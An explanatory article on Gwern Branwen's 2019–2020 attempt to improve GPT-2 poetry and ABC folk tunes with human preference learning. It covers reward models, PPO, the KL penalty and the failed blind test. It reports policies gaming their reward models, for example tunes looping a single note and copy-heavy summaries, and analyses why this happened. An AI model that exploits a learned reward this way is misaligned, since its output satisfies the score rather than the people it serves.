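# Gwern's attempt to improve GPT-2 poetry and folk music with human preference learning, 2019–2020

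## OpenAI's method and what Gwern wanted from it

Between November 2019 and January 2020, the independent writer Gwern Branwen tried to get better poems and folk tunes out of GPT-2, OpenAI's family of text-generating neural networks. He trained small versions of it on his own judgements of their output. After 23 rounds and about 7,400 ratings, the tuned music model did no better than the untuned one in a blind test. Gwern gave up and published the code, the data and a post-mortem.

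Gwern used preference learning, in which people choose between samples of a model's output, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the first network trains to produce output that the second predicts people will prefer. The technique later became a standard stage in training chatbots, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). By 2019 researchers had tried it mostly on Atari games and simulated robots, and OpenAI's version for GPT-2 was only weeks old when Gwern began using it.

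Gwern Branwen is a pseudonymous writer who lists his subjects on his website as AI, psychology and statistics. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, introducing an interview titled *Gwern*, credits him as one of the first to foresee the scaling of language models. By the autumn of 2019, he had spent most of a year getting GPT-2 to write poetry.

### Poems and tunes from next-word prediction

GPT-2 processes text as tokens, chunks that are often smaller than a word. A common word takes one token and a rare word several. Given up to 1,024 preceding tokens, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To generate text, a program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again. OpenAI released four sizes during 2019, from a small model in February to one with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) in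 November. OpenAI initially miscounted the parameters, as it explains in the README for *gpt-2*, so the "117M" and "124M" models are the same small network.

Anyone can specialise such a model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a narrower body of text. Gwern's *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry* describes how he fine-tuned the small model on about three million lines of verse from Project Gutenberg. He did the same with the next size up in May, and in October he and his collaborator Shawn Presser added contemporary poems. That month he also started working on music. His *GPT-2 Folk Music* describes a 117M model fine-tuned on 48,064 tunes from The Session, a website for Irish traditional music, and a December version trained on 205,304 tunes from two sites.

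A text model can write music because folk musicians already had a way of typing it. ABC notation, which Chris Walshaw developed, puts a tune into plain characters that software can turn into sound. One of the tunes that the December model generated, included in *GPT-2 Folk Music*, has this heading:

```
X:1
T:AlongtheMourneShore
M:3/4
L:1/8
K:G
```

X numbers the tune and T gives its title, without spaces because GPT-2 kept inserting stray ones that broke the notation, until Gwern deleted every space from the training data. M sets the metre at three beats to the bar, L makes the eighth note the unit of length, and K sets the key, G major. The rest is melody, which opens like this:

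```
DGA|"G"B3AG2|"Bm"(dB3)AB|"Em"(BG)(AG)GD|
```

Letters represent pitches, with lower case for the higher octave, and a number after a letter multiplies the note's length. Parentheses join notes into a slur, and vertical lines separate the bars. Chords for an accompanist are in quotation marks. The melody is four lines long, and a colon at the end marks a repeat.

The tune is decent. Every full bar adds up to six eighth notes (B3AG2 is 3 + 1 + 2), and the short last bar fits together with the three-note pickup at the start. The third line repeats the first except for the last bar, and the fourth begins like the second, then diverges and ends on G.

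Gwern nonetheless wanted more than next-token prediction could provide. Training for prediction raises the probability of whatever people wrote next, good or bad, so the model learns to imitate the average of its corpus. The objective doesn't measure a poem as a whole. When the model generates text, its output also becomes its input, so a line that has appeared twice becomes more likely to appear again. One of the early Gutenberg samples begins with a moonlit town and a tide at rest and ends in dozens of lines that rearrange a few words, such as "With a love that never will" and "With a sorrow never still".

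Sampling caused some of this. Gwern found that a low temperature, which makes the program pick the likeliest tokens more often, produced too many repeated lines in verse, and that a higher one helped. The complaint about global coherence also applies less to the music than to the poems. Nearly every ABC tune is shorter than 1,024 tokens, so the whole tune fits in the model's context window, and Gwern praised the folk model for repeating themes and ending properly.

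The folk music model had a different problem: past a certain point, training it to predict better made it copy more. When its prediction error on The Session fell to about 0.09, Gwern saw that the samples overlapped heavily with real tunes, so he went back to a model with an error of about 0.13. Rewarding the finished piece looked like a way around all of these problems, because a listener who hears a whole tune can mark it down for rambling or looping, however probable each note is.

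### From human choices to a score

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI described how to build such a reward in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They were interested in safety rather than verse. OpenAI's summary, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), gives the aim as bringing safety techniques closer to machines that talk with people, and so learning about human values through language.

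The process starts from an ordinary language model, ρ (rho) in the paper's notation. Given a prompt x, such as a few sentences from a novel, ρ generates four continuations, y₀ to y₃, and a human labeler picks the best. The researchers had first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but two good labelers would use the scale differently, and the ratings drifted as the model's output changed. Choices were more consistent, and with four options the labeler reads the prompt only once to compare them all.

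The next step is to train a reward model r, a network that takes a prompt and a continuation and returns a single number. Ziegler and colleagues made it from a copy of the language model, replacing the last layer, which normally yields token probabilities, with a randomly initialised one that yields the score. They trained it to make this quantity small:

loss(r) = −E[ log( exp r(x, y_b) / Σᵢ exp r(x, yᵢ) ) ]

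Here b is the number of the continuation that the labeler chose, so r(x, y_b) is its score. The sum Σᵢ runs over all four continuations, exp is the exponential function, log is the natural logarithm, and E is the average over all the comparisons collected. (The formula printed in the paper lacks the minus sign, which is needed if training is to minimise the loss.) The fraction inside the logarithm is the probability that the reward model assigns to the labeler's choice. If the model scores all four continuations equally, each has a probability of 25% and the loss is 1.39. The loss falls towards zero as the chosen continuations' scores rise further above the others.

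With only two options, which is how Gwern rated his samples, the fraction reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise contests into scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Suppose that tune A scores 1.5 and tune B scores 0.5. The gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is 0.73, so the model expects a listener to choose A 73% of the time. If the listener does, the loss for that comparison is 0.31; if he picks B, it is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores closer together. A gap of 2 would mean 88%, and a gap of zero a coin toss. Only differences count. One could add 100 to every score and change no prediction, so Ziegler and colleagues fixed the scale by giving the scores on ρ's own samples a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

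### Tuning the policy

The next step further trains a copy of the language model, called the policy (π), to write continuations that the reward model scores highly. The policy writes a continuation, the reward model scores the whole of it, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy. PPO makes tokens from samples that scored better than expected more probable and tokens from worse samples less probable, and it limits how far one update can go. This trial and error used two million continuations in each of OpenAI's runs. Human labelers could never have judged so many, which is why the method needs a reward model.

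The reward model is also the method's weak point, because it has learned from only a few thousand comparisons of text that ρ generated, and its scores for very different text are unreliable. A policy trained only to raise the score will find strange texts that the reward model overrates. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy this way, with an automatic sentiment classifier as the reward, it continued a tender passage from a novel with strings like "flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

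Their remedy is to pay the policy a reduced reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

R is the reward that PPO maximises. π(y|x) is the probability the policy gives to continuation y after prompt x, ρ(y|x) is the probability the original model gives to the same text, and β (beta) sets how heavily the difference is penalised. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own samples is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, so the deduction is called the KL penalty. If the policy has become 22,000 times as likely as the original to write some sentence, the logarithm is 10 and, with β at 0.1, the deduction is 1, which is one standard deviation of reward on the normalised scale.

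The deduction keeps the policy near text that the reward model can score accurately, and it stops the output from narrowing to a single high-scoring response. In the style experiments, the labelers judged only style, and the researchers relied on the deduction to keep the prose coherent and on topic.

The policy that would maximise R has an exact formula. It gives each text a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), which is the original model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the score. If one text scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of 2.7 when β is 1 and 22,000 when β is 0.1. In the ideal case, the method therefore reweights texts the original model could already write, so Gwern's small model had to be capable of producing good tunes before this training began.

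A bug showed the separate effects of the reward and the penalty. While the researchers slept, a change to OpenAI's code flipped the signs of both. The model kept writing fluent English but steered even innocent prompts towards sexually explicit text, which the labelers had been marking lowest.

The last step is to repeat the process. As the policy changes, people can compare its new samples, and the reward model can train again on the larger set of comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues tried doing this continuously, but found that it was hard to debug and hurt label quality. They instead recommended collecting a batch of comparisons, training the reward model, tuning the policy against it, drawing new samples, and repeating. Gwern's 23 rounds followed that pattern.

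### What OpenAI found and what it released

OpenAI ran its main experiments on the 774M model, six times the size of the one Gwern would use for music. In the two style tasks, the model wrote up to 24 tokens to continue a short excerpt from a novel, and labelers chose the happiest of four continuations in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. After OpenAI tuned the model on 5,000 of these comparisons, labelers preferred it to the untuned one on 86% of excerpts for descriptiveness and 88% for sentiment. Using four times as many comparisons brought no clear gain. The tuned sentiment model also beat a model trained against an automatic sentiment classifier for product reviews on 77% of excerpts, so the human choices contained information about positivity that the classifier didn't capture.

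These margins are large, but the judges came from the same pool of workers whose choices had trained the models. Ziegler and colleagues themselves call this circularity "perilous".

Summarization went less well. The researchers collected 60,000 comparisons for each of two sources, news articles and Reddit posts, but the tuned models became what they called "smart copiers". The models copied whole sentences from the source, which made up 98% of the sentences in the news summaries and 71% in the Reddit ones. Labelers preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones for 84% of the news articles and 96% of the Reddit posts, but they preferred the source's first three sentences, copied out by a program, even more. The researchers disagreed with the labelers and thought the human summaries were better. OpenAI suspected that labelers were taking a shortcut, since they were told to penalise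 inaccuracy but were not told to penalise copying, and a labeler in a hurry can quickly see that a copied sentence is accurate.

Both results were encouraging for an enthusiast working alone. One determined person could make five thousand choices, and someone rating for his own pleasure has no reason to take a hurried worker's shortcuts. But a single sentence can show cheerfulness or physical detail, and even the summaries were at most 75 tokens long. OpenAI had not tested whether the method could teach a model to keep a long piece coherent, which was what Gwern hoped for.

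OpenAI's published code also covered less than the research. It included only the simpler procedure, in which all the comparisons come from the original model's samples, and it worked only with the 124M model. According to the README reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *lm-human-preferences*, OpenAI had tested the training on machines with eight V100s, Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors. The release included labels from OpenAI's own experiments but no program for collecting new ones, so Gwern had to write one before he could rate any tunes.

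## The experiment, November 2019 to January 2020

### Poems

Gwern began trying out OpenAI's code in late October 2019, and he tuned his poetry models first, in the batches that OpenAI recommended.

He gave up on poetry after a few rounds. Poems were slow to rate because he had to read two closely and then decide which was less bad. They also failed in different ways. One might have the full moon rising at noon, while another has a dead man answering his widow's questions. Fixing these errors takes knowledge of different subjects, so a rating of one poem gives a reward model little information for scoring the next.

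By then, Gwern had recorded 5,306 ratings for poems, according to *Preference learning for ABC music generation* (Gwern, 2019), a set of changes to OpenAI's code. This was slightly more than OpenAI had needed to train its model to write cheerful text, though the figure may include ratings that Gwern's script assigned automatically.

Gwern switched from poetry to music because, he writes in *GPT-2 Folk Music*, preference learning "seemed to improve music more than the poetry". A listener can judge a tune in seconds, and bad tunes tend to share the same few faults, such as broken notation or endlessly repeated phrases.

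### The stray spaces

In the first music rounds, the model kept putting spaces in the wrong places, even after hundreds of ratings. These errors made abc2midi, the program that converts ABC notation into playable MIDI files, print warnings or reject the tune. Deleting a few spaces by hand would often have fixed the problem, but Gwern didn't want to reward invalid notation. He therefore had to pass over such tunes even when they sounded good, and many of his ratings were about spaces instead of melody.

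Shawn Presser suggested that the cause was GPT-2's token list, which OpenAI had built for ordinary English, with single spaces between words. He wondered whether GPT-2 could write correctly spaced ABC at all. In principle it could, because, as Ziegler and colleagues note, a program can turn any text into tokens and back without loss. Unusual spacing may still have been hard for the model to learn.

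The solution didn't depend on the exact cause. Apart from the heading, ABC uses spaces only to help human readers, so Gwern deleted every space from the training data with a one-line command and retrained the model for a few days. The new "spaceless" model regularly wrote tunes that abc2midi accepted without a warning, and Presser swore they sounded much better. Hundreds of ratings had failed to produce this improvement. Presser also experimented with a token list made for ABC, which would have shortened the tunes by more than a third. But the tunes already fitted into GPT-2's context window, and Gwern decided it wasn't worth the trouble.

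### Fitting the method onto two graphics cards

Gwern set up his music runs by editing OpenAI's settings for the descriptiveness task. The table compares the released settings with those in his patch of 22 December 2019.

| Setting | OpenAI's release | Gwern's patch |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics processors | 8 V100s | 2 consumer cards |
| Starting model | 124M | the same size, fine-tuned on folk tunes |
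| Prompt | 64 tokens from a book | "X:" (2 tokens) |
| Length of each sample | 24 tokens | 256 tokens |
| Samples per rating | 4 | 2 |
| Sampling temperature | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Ratings for the reward model | 4,992 | 16,900, including automatic ones |
| Samples per PPO step | 512 | 18 |
| PPO learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
| Samples per PPO run | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| β at the start | 0.15 | 0.02 |
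| KL target | 6 | 25 |

Most of the differences come from the hardware and the length of a tune. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), Hugging Face's reproduction of OpenAI's results, reports that the original code would run only on a machine with eight V100 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each, which Amazon rented out for about $31 an hour. The code splits each batch across the cards but has no gradient accumulation, which would let a small machine process a large batch in pieces before updating the network, so Gwern had to use smaller batches. His samples, including the prompt, were also three times as long as OpenAI's, and each PPO step used 18 of them, nine per card.

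A small batch makes each step less reliable. PPO uses the batch to estimate which tokens to make more probable, and an average over 18 samples is about five times as noisy as an average over 512. Gwern's learning rate, a tenth of OpenAI's, partly compensates because each noisy estimate changes the policy less, but it also slows learning.

Gwern does not give the number of samples generated in training, but the settings imply about 162,000 (9,000 PPO steps with 18 samples each), or 16% of the 1,000,000 in the configuration. Completing the million would have taken more than 55,000 steps. Each sample was 256 tokens long, so the run generated about 41 million tokens, more than the 24 million in a full run with OpenAI's released settings. But the reward model gives one score per sample, whatever its length, so Gwern's policy had far fewer scores to learn from, and training had to determine which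 of a sample's 256 tokens had earned its score.

The KL target also needs converting before one can compare it. At 25, Gwern's target is four times OpenAI's, which suggests that he let the policy wander much further from the original model. That depends on whether the divergence is a total for the sample or an average per token. Ziegler and colleagues define it with the probability of the whole continuation, which is the product of the token probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. Hugging Face likewise found that the code charges the penalty token by token, so a longer sample accumulates more of it. The target is therefore a total, and dividing by length gives:

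- OpenAI: 6 / 24 = 0.25 per token
- Gwern: 25 / 256 ≈ 0.10 per token

By this second calculation, Gwern's target was tighter, allowing about 40% as much divergence per token. Per-token divergence is an average, though, so a policy can concentrate most of its divergence in a few decisive tokens and stay close to the original elsewhere.

A target also constrains the policy only if β adjusts quickly enough. As RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* explains, the code raises β when the divergence is above the target, which pulls the policy back, and lowers β when the divergence is below it. In Hugging Face's formula, each adjustment is proportional to the number of samples in the step, so β can change by at most about 1% per step with 512 samples and 0.036% with 18. At the lower rate, β takes about 1,900 steps to double. Gwern's β also started at less than a seventh of OpenAI's.

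Two other features of the code suited short prose better than tunes. First, the program always generates a fixed number of tokens, even if the model writes its end-of-text marker sooner. After a short tune, the policy went on to something else, and long tunes broke off at 256 tokens. Second, the reward model's score comes from the sample's last token, wherever that falls in the music. Gwern changed the sampling script to generate 1,024 tokens for his own listening, so the policy trained on shorter pieces than it later produced for him.

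### The full-stop rule

One line of OpenAI's code made it impossible to train on ABC. In the style experiments, labelers saw continuations that ended at a full stop between the 16th and 24th tokens, so that they could judge something like a finished sentence. During PPO, the code enforced this by giving any continuation without such a full stop a fixed reward of −1, regardless of the reward model's score. The configuration file for a run sets the full stop as the place to cut a sample, but the penalty is in the training script.

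Folk tunes hardly ever contain a full stop, so nearly every tune earned −1, whether good or bad. This left PPO little to learn from, since it learns only from differences between rewards. The few exceptions would have taught it the wrong thing, because an average sample scores 0 on the reward model's normalised scale. A mediocre tune with a full stop in its title would therefore usually have scored higher than an excellent tune without one.

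Gwern found the rule and removed it by changing a single line. The patched code still cuts a tune at the first full stop after the 16th token, however, and discards the rest before the reward model receives it. One polka in *GPT-2 Folk Music* has a second title that begins "HannyChristen.Bd.VBaselII", and the reward model would have scored a tune like that on its titles alone, without any of the notes. Such tunes were probably a small minority.

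### Forty hours of listening

Gwern's rating script played him two tunes and recorded which he preferred. He needed about 10 seconds per tune and rated about 200 pairs an hour. Over the whole project he spent more than 40 hours rating and accumulated 7,429 hand ratings.

That total counts each tie twice, so Gwern made somewhat fewer than 7,429 separate judgements. Entering a tie as two ratings with opposite winners is a simple way to fit it into the Bradley–Terry model, since the combined loss is smallest when the two scores are equal.

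The script assigned many more ratings without any listening. A tune lost automatically if it was invalid or matched a pattern that Gwern already knew to be bad. These auto-ratings brought the total to 25,508 and made up about 71% of the reward model's training data. They took no time and spared Gwern the dullest comparisons, but they could teach the reward model only about faults that a simple program can detect, not about which of two tunes without such faults is more beautiful.

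### The collapses

The PPO runs had a habit of collapsing. For a while the policy would write varied tunes, and then it would start to produce near-identical ones that repeated a note or a short figure to the end. This invented example shows the type:

```
X:1
T:Example
M:4/4
L:1/8
K:D
D2D2D2D2|D2D2D2D2|D2D2D2D2|D2D2D2D2|
D2D2D2D2|D2D2D2D2|D2D2D2D2|D2D2D2D2|
```

The notation is valid. Every bar holds the four quarter notes the metre requires, and abc2midi would convert the piece without errors. No listener would choose it over a real tune, but the reward model gave high scores to output of this kind, so PPO trained GPT-2 to produce more of it.

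Gwern first added the repetitive patterns to his script's blacklist. Tunes containing them then lost automatically, which gave the reward model thousands of examples of what not to reward, but later runs still collapsed.

He also tried a stronger KL penalty in the last run, in mid-January 2020, but it didn't solve the problem either. One reason may be that the penalty for looping is small, because the original GPT-2 already gives a high probability to a loop continuing once it has begun. If the original model gives each next token of a loop a probability of 95% and the policy gives it 99.9%, each token adds only 0.05 to the divergence, and 200 tokens add about 10. If the original model would start such a loop in one tune out of a thousand and the policy does so every time, the start adds another 7. The total of 17 is still well below Gwern's target of 25, even though the policy writes nothing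 but loops. A penalty strong enough to prevent this would also hold back most of the changes that Gwern wanted.

### The blind test

After 23 rounds, Gwern compared the tuned model with an untuned one. He listened to 210 pairs of tunes, one from each model, without knowing which was which. He preferred the tuned model's tune in 93 pairs.

Gwern's post-mortem gives the tuned model's win rate as 46%, but 93 out of 210 is 44%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 38% to 51%. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in nine, so the result isn't good evidence that the tuning did harm. It does make a large benefit unlikely. OpenAI's tuned models had won 86% and 88% of their comparisons in the style tasks, and even a model with a true win rate of 55% would be unlikely to score as low as Gwern's did.

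Gwern made all the judgements himself. This matters less than it would in most experiments, because the aim was to fit his own taste. In a comment on the LessWrong post *on learning to summarize*, about OpenAI's later work, he asks "who better than me to rate my preferred ABC samples?" But the test can't show what other listeners would prefer, and Gwern's own choices may have been inconsistent. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other only about 60% of the time when choosing among four samples. Inconsistent choices pull any result towards 50% and can hide a small improvement.

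The sampling settings are a more serious weakness, since Gwern used a temperature of 0.95 for one model and a top-p of 0.95 for the other. At a temperature of 0.95, the program slightly favours likely tokens but can still pick any token. With a top-p of 0.95, it considers only the most likely tokens, just enough of them to cover 95% of the probability. If each token has a 1% chance of being a blunder, a tune of 200 tokens has an 87% chance of containing at least one, and top-p removes many of these blunders. OpenAI's sampling script has a setting for temperature but none for top-p, so the untuned model probably had the advantage.

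It's also unclear whether the tuning started from the same untuned model that was used in the comparison. Gwern calls the baseline "spaceless", his name for the model trained on tunes from The Session. The tuning may have started from the later "combined" model, which was also trained on a much larger and more varied collection from ABCnotation.com. The patch of 22 December starts from a model called "117M-irish", a name that goes back to the Session model of October, but the final tuned model's filename contains "abccombined". If the starting points differed, the two models in the test differed in their training tunes as well as in tuning. Gwern thought the extra tunes had improved his music model, which would have given the tuned model an advantage, but he may also have preferred the plainer Irish repertoire.

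Gwern thought the tuning had reduced repetition. This is compatible with the test, in which he chose the better tune rather than the less repetitive one. Folk music needs some repetition, and a tune that varies its theme and then returns to it may please more than one that keeps introducing new material. But he formed this impression over months of listening to a model he knew he had tuned, and he had hoped for this change. Counting the repeated bars in both sets of samples would be a better check.

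## Gwern's explanations of the failure, tested

In his post-mortem, *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, Gwern mostly blames the reward model, which he thinks never learned his taste well enough to guide PPO. He suggests this was because he had too few ratings, compared tunes that had nothing in common, chose the training settings by intuition, and got most of the ratings from a script. In September 2020, after OpenAI published better results with larger models, he argued that model size mattered too.

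### The missing accuracy figure

Gwern doesn't report how often the reward model predicted his choice between two tunes it hadn't trained on. A model that had learned nothing would be right 50% of the time. If Gwern's was right about that often, it gave PPO no useful signal, and the failure came from the ratings or the network. If it was right 65% of the time, PPO is the most likely cause.

Even a mediocre reward model can be useful. In 2024 Shengyi Huang and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's later work on summarization. Their largest reward model, with 6.9 billion parameters, predicted only 69% of human choices in the validation data. Yet when they used GPT-3.5 as the judge, their best tuned model's summaries beat human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

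If Gwern had set aside 500 hand ratings for testing, he could have measured the reward model's accuracy to within about four percentage points. He published all of his ratings, so anyone can still run this test, but it has to exclude the auto-ratings, because a reward model that got 95% of those right and guessed at random on the hand ratings would score 82% overall without having learned anything about taste.

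The collapses are indirect evidence of a weak reward model, since it gave high scores to tunes that repeated a single note. By the end, Gwern's blacklist held more than a hundred patterns. He noted in a script comment that the reward model apparently couldn't learn that exact repetition is bad in general, and it seems to have learned to penalize particular strings instead. Gwern thought of rejecting any tune that gzip could compress too much, which would have caught every kind of repetition, but he never got around to it.

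But a reward model that fails on strange samples can still rank ordinary ones well. OpenAI's next paper on the method, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), reports that as researchers optimized a policy harder against a reward model, people liked the summaries less than the model predicted, and eventually they preferred summaries with lower scores. The loops therefore show that Gwern's reward model failed when PPO optimized against it, but they don't show how well it judged normal tunes.

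Gwern's code also contains a possible cause that he didn't list. In his ratings file, every tune follows two exclamation marks, which stand in for a prompt, and a spelled-out end-of-text marker. Less-than signs pad short tunes to 256 tokens. During PPO, the prompt was "X:", no marker came before the tune, and the policy generated all 256 tokens itself. The reward model's score comes from the last token, so the model learned to score short tunes after a long row of less-than signs but then had to score the policy's samples after a note or a bar line. This mismatch may have made little difference, but because of it the reward model could have done well on held-out ratings and still scored the policy's output inaccurately.

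### Too few ratings

Gwern favours this explanation. He notes that OpenAI collected 60,000 comparisons for each summarization task, and guesses that music, which is subtler, might need 10 to 100 times as many. By his estimate, a million ratings would take a paid labeler more than 8,333 hours and cost over $100,000.

OpenAI's style tasks don't support Gwern's explanation. When Ziegler and colleagues compared models trained on 5,000 and 20,000 human choices, labelers preferred the model with less data on 48% of excerpts for sentiment and 47% for descriptiveness, nearly a tie. For sentiment, 2,500 choices were enough. The summarization results are erratic. On Reddit posts, the model trained on 60,000 choices beat the one trained on 15,000 on 79% of posts but lost to the one trained on 30,000 on 60%. On news articles, it beat the 30,000-choice model and narrowly lost to the 15,000-choice model.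 The researchers suspected that noise had affected these results.

A simulation is closer to Gwern's case, because it used the 124M model. A sentiment classifier replaced the human labeler and always chose the continuation it scored highest. The researchers compared a policy that learned from a limited number of these choices with one trained with PPO directly on the classifier's scores. The first policy needed 20,000 to 60,000 choices to do nearly as well as the second.

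That is a higher standard than Gwern's, since he only wanted to beat the untuned model. But the simulated labeler never contradicted itself, and it chose among four samples each time. Such a choice carries at most two bits of information, while Gwern's choices between two samples carried at most one each, so his hand ratings held less than a fifth of the information in 20,000 simulated choices.

Sentiment may also be unusually easy to learn. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks needed little data because a network trained to predict text can learn to classify sentiment from very few examples. Knowing whether a scene is happy helps a network predict the next sentence of a novel. A network predicting the next bar of a folk tune benefits from knowing the key and metre, but these don't distinguish good tunes from dull ones. A reward model that starts from a folk music model therefore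 probably has more to learn from the ratings.

Gwern's own runs give some support to his view. Early on, the policy collapsed within about 3,000 PPO steps. As the ratings accumulated, some runs lasted 9,000 steps, and the tunes that fooled the reward model seemed to him to be gradually getting more complex. More ratings seem to have helped, but he was also adjusting the settings during these months, and the number of auto-ratings grew along with the number of hand ratings.

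### Pairs of unrelated tunes

OpenAI's labelers always compared continuations of the same excerpt. Gwern compared tunes that shared only the opening "X:", which he later thought may have been a mistake. He likens this to running an experiment on random people instead of identical twins. If one twin drinks more milk and grows taller, genes can't explain the difference. With unrelated children, the experiment needs many more subjects for the genetic differences to average out.

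The same arithmetic applies to tunes. Suppose that returning to the opening theme makes a tune one point better on some scale, and that all the other differences between two random tunes make the gap in their scores vary with a standard deviation of five points. Estimating the value of the theme's return with a standard error of a quarter of a point then takes (5/0.25)² = 400 pairs. If the two tunes share their first half and the standard deviation falls to one point, it takes (1/0.25)² = 16. The real numbers would be higher, because a rating records only which tune won and not by how much, but shared openings would still greatly reduce the number of pairs needed.

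Shared openings also have drawbacks. They make tunes more similar and so harder to choose between. A reward model also can't learn from them what makes a good opening, which matters because Gwern's policy had to write its tunes from the beginning. He suggests in hindsight that real tunes could have supplied the openings. The model would first add one note to a nearly complete tune, then two, then three, until it was composing the whole piece.

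His rating script would have needed changes too, because it played only about the first ten seconds of each tune. At the script's default tempo, that is five or six bars of 4/4, so two tunes that differed only after that point would have sounded identical.

The short playing time was also a risk with unrelated tunes. Gwern reasoned that a tune that starts badly is unlikely to become excellent, but one that starts well can still fall into a loop. He read the notation on the screen while he listened, so he could have spotted many of these loops, but he was choosing quickly and mostly by ear. He doubled the time to 20 seconds for the blind test, so it covered more of each tune than the ratings used to train the reward model.

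OpenAI never tried the style tasks with unrelated samples, so we can't tell from its results how much the shared excerpts helped. The statistical argument is sound, and of all the changes Gwern proposes to his ratings, this one would have required the least extra listening.

### Untuned settings and unstable PPO

Gwern picked settings such as the learning rate from experience. He later regretted this, because the reward model usually trained in less than an hour and he could have tried a few hundred combinations in three months. He still wondered whether a different learning rate would have made the reward model good enough. But he would have needed a way to rank the results of a search, and the obvious one is accuracy on held-out ratings. Searching over PPO settings was impractical, since a single run could take a day or more.

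The code itself works. Hugging Face reproduced the style tasks in 2023 and got almost the same learning curves as OpenAI's program. For summarization, a run took almost four days on eight V100s, and the team found the training so brittle that it didn't attempt a full reproduction.

The samples from that summarization run resemble Gwern's collapsed tunes. Hugging Face's version of the report for a 2024 machine-learning conference includes a response to a Reddit post by someone expecting a baby. The response repeats "We're dating now" over and over. The reward model scored it 2.09, and the KL penalty subtracted only 0.59. Another response, which began with a sensible sentence about a trading card and then drifted into an unrelated news story, scored −0.48. The repetitive response scored higher even after the penalty, as repetitive output did in Gwern's runs.

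The 2024 study by Huang and colleagues shows how much the outcome of training depends on luck. They trained models of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters with the same learning rate and four random seeds per size. A seed determines the random choices made during training, and nothing else differed between runs of the same size. Two of the four 1B runs went wrong. Their KL divergence rose to about 50 and 85, and they earned higher rewards than the others, but the GPT-3.5 judge preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. One of these policies had started omitting the spaces between words. Huang and colleagues describe this failure only in the smallest models.

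Gwern's model was an eighth of that size, and each of his PPO steps used 18 samples where theirs used 512, so his runs could have collapsed without any mistake on his part. But bad luck with seeds can't explain months of collapses. In the failed 1B runs, PPO raised the reward as it was supposed to, but the reward was wrong. This fits Gwern's view that the reward model was the root of the problem and that PPO made its errors worse.

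Instability may also have affected the blind test. Gwern stopped his last run at about 7,000 steps, shortly before he expected it to collapse, and tested only that version. If his policy followed the pattern in OpenAI's summarization work, it could have peaked much earlier. Comparing versions from several points in the run would have shown whether the policy had ever improved.

### Auto-ratings

Gwern worried that the auto-ratings had taught the reward model about notation instead of music. He still thought it reasonable to mark down the repetitive tunes on his blacklist, but was less sure about the tunes with invalid notation, which made up most of the data by the end. A network that can greatly reduce its loss by detecting bad notation may learn little else.

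The loss function limits this problem. In the Bradley–Terry model, each rating changes the scores in proportion to the probability that the reward model gave to the wrong answer. Once the reward model gives a valid tune a 98% chance of beating a broken one, that rating has a weight of 0.02, while a pair it gives even odds has a weight of 0.5. Easy auto-ratings therefore soon have little effect, and the harder hand ratings account for more of the learning.

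But the script also has a bug that makes some ratings random. Gwern writes that when both tunes in a pair are broken, the script records a tie. In the published version, an earlier line catches every pair whose first tune is broken and gives the win to the second, so the line for ties never runs. Because the script shuffles the tunes before pairing them, the winner is random when both are broken. If half the tunes in a batch were broken, pairs with two broken tunes would make up a third of its auto-ratings.

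On average, choosing winners at random trains the reward model to treat both tunes as equally bad, as ties would, so the bug adds noise without favouring any kind of tune. But the model can never learn to predict these random ratings, so they keep their weight of about 0.5 while the weight of the useful auto-ratings shrinks. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Gwern's file labels the auto-ratings, so the explanation would be simple to test by training one reward model with them and another without, then comparing the two on held-out hand ratings.

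### Model size

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* gave Gwern a new argument. OpenAI trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the comparisons raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. A 6.7B model trained on all the data came close to a single human's accuracy.

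In an online discussion of the paper that September, Gwern took this as support for his diagnosis. He argued that larger models learn more from each rating, so OpenAI's reward model could finally capture what people preferred and give PPO a useful signal. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah guessed that the improvement over OpenAI's 2019 results came mainly from better labels and larger models. Gwern doubted that labels had been the problem in his own project.

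The blogger nostalgebraist was more suspicious of the reinforcement learning, which Gwern had found frustrating and unstable. He said the reward model might have been fine, and that OpenAI might have done something right or just had the resources to keep trying until a run worked. The failed runs of Huang and colleagues make this suspicion reasonable. When half the seeds fail, a laboratory that can do four runs will probably get a good one, but someone with two consumer graphics cards may not.

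The same study also supports Gwern. All three sizes of reward model trained on the same human choices, so better labels can't explain why accuracy rose with size. It went from 63% at 1B parameters to 67% at 2.8B and 69% at 6.9B, or about two points per doubling.

OpenAI's figures suggest roughly how much more data or a larger model would have helped Gwern. Going from 7,429 ratings to 60,000, about three doublings, would have added about 3 points of accuracy. Going from his 124M model to the 774M model that OpenAI used in 2019, about 2.6 doublings, would have added nearly 5. A larger model would therefore have helped more than another 50,000 ratings, but if his reward model's accuracy was close to 50%, both together would have raised it only to about 58%. This estimate applies results for summaries to music, and Gwern's model and dataset were both slightly smaller than any that OpenAI tested.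 Still, it suggests that if the reward model had learned almost nothing, neither shortage explains the whole failure.

### Taste

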